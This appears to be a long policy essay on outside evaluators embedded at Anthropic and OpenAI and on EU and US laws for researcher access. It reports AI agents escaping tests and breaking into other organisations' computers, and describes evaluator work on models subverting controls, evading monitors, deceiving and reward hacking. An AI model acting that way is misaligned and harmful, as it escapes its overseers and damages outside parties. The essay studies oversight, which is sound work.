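Anthropic announced in October that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

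METR began studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in August, a month before Amodei's pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The material also covered unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

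METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times the earlier pace or as high as 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

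When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The first explanation would be a reason to give the figure of 1.9 less weight and the second a reason to give it more, but the index cannot show which is right.

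METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. These estimates are imprecise, and a ratio of 1.1 would hardly be worth reporting, while one of 2.9 would be extraordinary. AP (2026) was less cautious. It reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and its opening summary did not limit the claim to well-specified tasks.

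### What Anthropic removed

The published figures are fairly weak support for METR's conclusion, which METR based more on evidence that readers could not see. Mowshowitz suspects that the index is "merely the legible case they are allowed to make". The material Anthropic removed included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, which is one of the things the public most needs to know.

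Anthropic told METR that the removals were meant to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than most, because a report about the dangers of fast AI research would be self-defeating if it taught competitors how to go faster. METR published its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

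Readers still have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence, and METR warns that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A trustworthy evaluator's word may be enough when the evidence is clear, but other experts might read ambiguous evidence differently, and they can't see this evidence. Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing any secrets by giving the same evidence to a second evaluator and letting both publish their interpretations.

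METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

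Anthropic's public statement was defensible, because its best estimate was below 2. But the statement left out the company's doubt, which mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had probably been crossed by November.

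Testing from outside could not have uncovered this difference between two versions of a document. The same comparison would be useful in AI ethics research, where a researcher could, for example, compare a company's published account of why it released a product with the memo managers read when they decided to release it.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said that, depending on the project, the evaluators would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

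Apollo Research has the longest of the pilots with a stated length. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did plan it, monitors could detect the relevant reasoning.

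Apollo will publish two reports, covering its methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess. OpenAI approves in advance a list of people Apollo can talk to, and Apollo must inform the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

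Requiring OpenAI to confirm statements keeps out true ones that it would prefer not to confirm. The company has some reason to want confirmation, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story, but it can correct a false statement if it is allowed to reply.

METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample from checkpoints and records. This is a sensible way to find problems nobody expected, although OpenAI chose the run.

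Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices from early December. Transluce's staff will check how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They will have access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and some of OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

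OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides devices, office space and computing power. Transluce controls its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information.

Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is harder to defend, because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, and internal models are the ones outsiders can learn least about in other ways. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company should see them, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act.

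In Goodfire's pilot, by contrast, the firm's researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is a poor substitute for an outside critic because its findings are mainly for people inside OpenAI.

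### Five conditions for trusting an embedded evaluator

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what embedding should involve. It has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who tested the face-analysis products. Employees of METR and Transluce also signed in a personal capacity, and their organisations stand to benefit if companies follow the letter. The letter sets out five conditions, which the table below compares with the arrangements at the two companies.

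| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control their reports and receive nothing that depends on their findings | METR took no payment for its November assessment; Accenture is investing alongside Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| Several organisations bring different expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards |
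| Methods, terms and findings are public, with narrow redactions | METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive | Apollo and Transluce can explain their terms; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and confident of funding | Further access depends on Anthropic | Further access depends on OpenAI |
| Access equals that of highly privileged employees | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to each project; Transluce says it is not comparable to an employee's |

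Anthropic comes closer to the fifth condition than OpenAI does. The letter asks for access to the same systems, data and physical spaces as senior staff doing comparable work, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. It also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees, which are hard to have when the company has to approve each person first.

The letter allows redactions for trade secrets, privacy, security and public safety, so the Forum would accept the reason Anthropic gave for its removals in November. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and that the categories of sensitive material are fixed in advance, but that Anthropic decides what falls into them. Someone outside the company would be a better judge of that.

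OpenAI does well on the part of the third condition that calls for evaluators to have direct contact with a company's board. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which gives it recourse if the staff it works with every day are causing the problem.

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into agreed terms. AEF-1 is the Forum's own standard for the terms on which outside evaluators work, and its early users included METR, Transluce and SecureBio, according to the letter. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements without working through each organisation's announcement. Readers may also learn from this documentation that an evaluator had little access, although the standard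 does not oblige companies to give more.

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it studies has a reason to please them. METR and Transluce avoid this by refusing payment, although they accept computing power. METR used most of its free access from Anthropic for data analysis. Free computing is a weaker temptation than money because it mostly supports the study itself and does little for the evaluator afterwards.

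The Forum allows evaluators to be paid, but it objects to payment that depends on the findings and to evaluators that have other significant business with the company. Northeastern University's team avoided the first problem by accepting a fixed price from pymetrics and receiving all the money before delivering its results. But a firm that hopes for another contract may soften a report even when its current fee is guaranteed.

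Accenture is the most difficult case. Anthropic says the work, led by Accenture's AI business Faculty, will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company would spend at least $200 million a year if it spread its expected investment evenly over five years. Accenture would therefore lose a great deal if the partnership ended. It also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that frightened customers away could hurt its main business.

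But that kind of money could pay for a lot of evaluators. METR's most important study of the year had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examining a company that was changing every week. A non-profit that refuses all payment from AI companies needs donors, who may not be willing to fund hundreds of people. Companies could pay into a common fund that somebody else distributes, so that no company chooses or rewards its own evaluator. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

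An evaluator that refuses a company's money is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to grant it access. A reader commenting on METR's spring report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in May. By the autumn, the companies also had something to lose. If METR had left, a firm that had promised embedded evaluators to a worried public would have had to explain why.

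Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside the banks they oversee. The comparison usefully describes the daily work but leaves out the examiners' authority. Examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes a report, whereas METR's access to Anthropic rests on an agreement.

### Critics and replies

The critics of OpenAI's pilots mostly want embedding to succeed. Sydney Von Arx founded Nightingale, the group that uncovered the agents' posts on the German wiki. She told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because staff "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the evaluators could read the Slack messages that OpenAI's staff send each other.

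Her point about Slack is good if evaluators want to know how people made a decision, because colleagues often argue about a problem in messages long before anyone writes a formal document. But a whole company's messages include private conversations and other people's secrets, and few employees can read all of them. OpenAI could give evaluators the channels used by the teams they are studying, which would be closer to what an employee on those teams sees.

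Mowshowitz thinks it is good that OpenAI is voluntarily running the pilots with credible partners, but he also thinks they clearly fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

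OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools, chosen because they mattered most for the claims under study.

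Starting small is reasonable when an arrangement could leak valuable secrets, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The reply about standards is weaker, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already given METR wider access. The approved list is also harder to accept from a company that had recently dismissed its technical contact for METR, since other staff may already be wary of talking to evaluators.

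Limited access is a particular problem for Apollo because of the kind of claims it is testing. One clear example would disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but searching part of the records cannot prove it. If models made an attempt in one of every 10,000 sessions, an evaluator who read 5,000 random sessions would have about a 61% chance of finding none. If the company picked the sessions, the evaluator couldn't calculate that chance.

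EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale similarly warned on 4 December that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo could still publish something useful by stating how much it searched and how rare subversion attempts would have to be to escape notice. If it said only that it found no subversion, readers could easily mistake that for reassurance.

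Anthropic has given more access, so its critics mostly focus on what reaches the public. Brinsa complains that readers of METR's November report "got the verdict without the evidence". Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are examining, and that results are hard to compare when everyone uses different methods. Repeating a test may also require access to the model's weights, so other people may be unable to check a result even if the original evaluator had excellent access.

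Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, which would help readers see whether a company had dealt with earlier criticism. They also want the company to publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt. Meta already has to respond to its Oversight Board's recommendations, although it can reject them. Without at least a duty to respond, a company could get credit for openness by hosting evaluators for years without changing anything.

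### Embedded evaluators and AI ethics

In 2019, Mittelstadt asked for access to commercial development settings so that researchers could study local practices and work out what principles such as fairness required there. In the embedded projects of 2026, METR studied the speed of AI research and the misbehaviour of agents, Apollo is looking for subversion, and Transluce is checking tests for deception and similar faults. None of the three organisations set out to learn whom a product disadvantages, or what happens when someone on a company's ethics staff objects to a launch.

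This is understandable, because agents had just broken into other organisations' computers and METR and Apollo specialise in that kind of danger. Some of the evaluators have wider interests. Transluce works on child safety, and its pilot covers manipulation among other behaviours, so its work is closer than the others' to the experience of ordinary users. In its letter, the Forum says that embedding should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

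Many of the methods would also work for ethics research. An ethicist would need interviews and a comparison of private and public documents, both of which METR used, to find out why a company rewarded its chatbot for users' approval. Anthropic's description of embedded evaluation includes following "the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed", which is very nearly what Mittelstadt asked for.

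Some of the rules would not carry over as well. Ahlawat and colleagues learned how little authority ethics staff had because the staff told them in confidence. Under the terms Apollo accepted, researchers could not have published the remark "It doesn't matter what you find" based only on the account of the person who heard it. They would have had to ask the company to confirm it or find evidence elsewhere.

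## Can the law make companies open up to researchers?

Every evaluator who worked inside an AI company in 2026 was there because the company had agreed to it. A law can require companies to give access, but much depends on who gets it. Regulators can demand information to check whether a company is obeying the rules, and they usually keep what they learn confidential. Auditors, whom the company normally hires and pays, compare its conduct with a fixed standard. Independent researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers, which is closest to what Mittelstadt wanted. Most laws that apply to AI give access to regulators, some also require audits, and very few help independent researchers.

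The main exception is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022. Lawmakers wrote it with social networks and online shops in mind, but it now covers ChatGPT too.

### Two rights to data

The Act's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, people's health, elections or fundamental rights. Outside auditors then check the companies' safeguards. The companies publish the results, which Scott and Jahangir (2026) call "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

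Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two rights. One is access to data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Both non-profit groups and universities qualify, and they apply directly to the company. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, researchers in the first year faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data.

The other right is to data that the company keeps to itself. The Weizenbaum Institute's examples include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. Researchers could not use this right until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A request now goes through five steps:

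1. The researcher applies through an EU website and explains how the data would help people to understand a systemic risk, or to judge what the company is doing about it. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, and show that they can protect the data and cannot get it publicly.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the application. The decision belongs to the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
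3. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request for the data.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so on only two grounds. Either it does not have the data, or providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request.
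5. The coordinator decides whether to change the request. The rules also provide for mediation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

This design corrects several faults of Facebook's voluntary projects with academics. The company doesn't choose the researchers or their questions. A trade secret may justify changing how a researcher sees the data, but the company cannot simply refuse access. The Irish regulator can end access for a researcher who stops meeting the conditions, as a legal commentary on Mondaq notes, but the company cannot.

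Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold. These could solve a problem that Wagner noticed at Meta, where academics could not make precise requests for data they didn't know existed. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a September 2026 keynote that the catalogues are superficial so far. Bruns (2026) includes notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

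### Nearly a year without an approval

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) draws on an 18-month pilot with regulators. Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions on access to internal data in late February 2026. On 20 May, a European Commission official said researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, Weller said regulators still had not approved any requests.

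One of the earliest requests came from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the group says it wants to know whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the group was already using its access. That is hard to reconcile with what Weller said 12 days later, so the request was probably still pending.

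Some of the delay comes from caution. Coordinators question applicants over several rounds, and a researcher who wants to compare two platforms has to apply twice. Pierri and colleagues warn that regulators and university data protection officers worry about legal liability and may impose restrictions that the research does not need. They also point out that researchers need data to win a grant, but need a grant to get through a long application for data. The official who spoke in May said the process was improving, and the first cases under any new law are likely to be slow.

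Companies have also resisted. While the EU was drafting the rules, they argued that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, but Weller noted that the companies regularly sell such data. In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, some platforms hinted at legal action. Others proposed that academics state their hypotheses and let the company test them, the arrangement Wagner criticised at Meta.

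Neither the Act nor the detailed rules define "data", as Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier*, and this may cause longer-lasting trouble. Companies tend to take the word to mean anonymous, numerical datasets that they have already defined and aggregated. On that reading, a researcher could learn how many people clicked on a recommendation but could not read the memo explaining why the company made it. The Weizenbaum Institute's broader reading fits the purpose of the law better, because click counts alone cannot show whether a company took reasonable precautions. Nobody will know which reading prevails until a coordinator approves a request for internal documents and the company complies.

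### X, Meta and TikTok

The European Commission's known cases about researchers' access concern public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data automatically and its process for requesting access was needlessly hard. The fine also covered X's paid "verified" badges and its advertising archive. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard for researchers to get.

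Neither Meta nor TikTok appears to have paid a fine for this. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts total fines under the Act at €870 million, with 86% of that falling on two Chinese shopping sites, AliExpress and Temu. X's fine accounts for the rest.

The case against X still shows how much a law can change a researcher's legal position. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in the United States for collecting posts with automated tools, but in the EU it broke the law by forbidding eligible researchers to do much the same thing. Even with a legal right to data, researchers can face long disputes. Pierri and colleagues cite a German court decision that would have forced X to share data with researchers, but X challenged the decision.

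### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's stricter rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). From then on, vetted researchers can ask for OpenAI's internal data, and a wider group can ask for data that is public on ChatGPT.

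The right to public data will probably help researchers little, because most people's conversations with a chatbot are private. Researchers will depend much more on the vetted route, and it is unclear how much of ChatGPT that covers. The Act has no category for chatbots. ChatGPT qualified because of its web search feature, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but people also use ChatGPT without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system", and they expect this to become clear as the Commission supervises the company.

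If OpenAI released another flattering update in 2027, a psychologist could argue that flattery threatens users' mental well-being, one of the listed risks, and request the results of the company's user trials and its testers' comments. OpenAI might reply that its reward settings are trade secrets and offer to let the psychologist examine them on the company's computers. It might also reply that the flattery occurs in ordinary chat, which is not a search service. The second reply is more serious because it could end the request altogether.

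Before the designation, Pierri and colleagues argued that large language models already met all the Act's criteria, since millions of Europeans use them and they could influence elections. A threshold based on the number of users is easy to apply, but it misses small services that may do serious harm. A companion chatbot with two million lonely users would fall well below it, as would hiring software that most applicants never knowingly use.

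### Outside evaluators in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. These developers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks. The details about outsiders are in a code of practice, which companies can sign to help show they comply. Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. They also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access after release, and not to take legal action against those who follow the agreed rules.

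That resembles the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers a narrower range of research. The code requires developers to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but can conclude that these are not systemic. An ethicist who wants to study how a model treats disabled job applicants therefore has no guaranteed access. The company also chooses its evaluators.

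The European Commission's AI Office is trying to make that choice less arbitrary. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. An evaluator with as much at stake in its client's business as Accenture has in Anthropic's ought to score badly on financial independence.

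### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. From that date, companies had to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had explained in advance (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it. An academic could serve as one, but would work on the Commission's questions and under its confidentiality rules.

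*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies before the end of August. It asked, among other things, what access the companies gave outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*). Researchers cannot tell from most published reports whether a company took its evaluators' advice. The companies' answers could therefore be very useful to them, but the answers go to the Commission and not to the public.

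After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

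Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked for full enforcement. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. That would be difficult, since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's article.

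### The research exemption

The AI Act may not apply to the incidents. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the agents escaped during tests. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

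The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents attacked real computers, but neither company intended its tests to reach the outside world, so the companies' argument is fairly strong for a model that nobody outside the company had yet used. It is much weaker for a model already on sale, because the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life and a dangerous test result is evidence about the product.

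The outcome also matters for ethics because companies make many of their most important choices before release, such as which training target to use, how to measure fairness and how to respond to a tester's doubts. If the exemption is broad, even the regulator may have trouble demanding records of those choices unless it can connect them to a product on the market.

From December 2027, the Act will also require certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using them, and to notify the authorities of the results. A city planning another welfare-fraud model would probably have to do this. The objections of a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council might then reach a regulator, but outside researchers would still need a public records request to read the full file.

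### American laws and voluntary pledges

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside evaluators, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company could probably meet the disclosure requirement by saying that none were involved. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

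New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill would open companies to the government without giving academics a right of access. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter written after METR's May 2026 report, objected that virtually every AI bill in Congress focused on tests before public release, although METR had found serious risks inside the companies. The newsletter called on Congress to make assessments like METR's compulsory, which would prevent a company from quietly withdrawing from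 one.

| Law | What regulators get | Outside audits or evaluations | What independent researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Data and explanations of how algorithms work | Yearly audits | Public data, and internal data if vetted |
| EU AI Act | Information and access to models | Expected under the code of practice, with exceptions | No general right |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Companies must disclose their use of evaluators | No right |
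| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports, and an office to oversee developers | Disclosure, much as in California | No right |

Governments have also asked companies for promises. In the White House accord of 2026, companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, and OpenAI's narrow pilots were meant to fulfil that pledge. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported a safety group's complaint that the call has no force. The wording supports the complaint, since a company can decline outside testing it considers inappropriate and still keep its promise.

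### Compulsion or invitation

Voluntary access has come much faster than access under the law. METR had deeper access to Anthropic by October 2026, about a month after the company promised it. By then, researchers had been able to request internal data under the Digital Services Act for almost a year, apparently without result.

Voluntary access has also been more thorough than access required by law, as METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff show. A law can require a company to hand over documents, but it can hardly make employees speak frankly, and companies that fear a fine may have lawyers prepare every answer.

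But companies that invite researchers in, as pymetrics did, are rarely the ones that most need scrutiny. Article 40 imposes the same duties on companies whether or not they welcome researchers. Researchers also keep their right to public data under EU law if a company closes a tool it had offered voluntarily, as Meta did with CrowdTangle.

Precedents take many years to build up, and if companies can leave whenever a case might embarrass them, the collection will lack many of the cases that later developers most need. The European system may also become faster over time, but its definitions will stay narrow unless someone changes them.

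Laws can also change. Pierri and colleagues describe campaigns that call the Digital Services Act censorship, and threats to use tariffs as leverage against it. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the Act has worked, including what role outside groups should play in enforcing it. Researchers could use the consultation to ask for a definition of "data" that includes internal documents, and for confirmation that a chatbot's conversations count as well as its searches.
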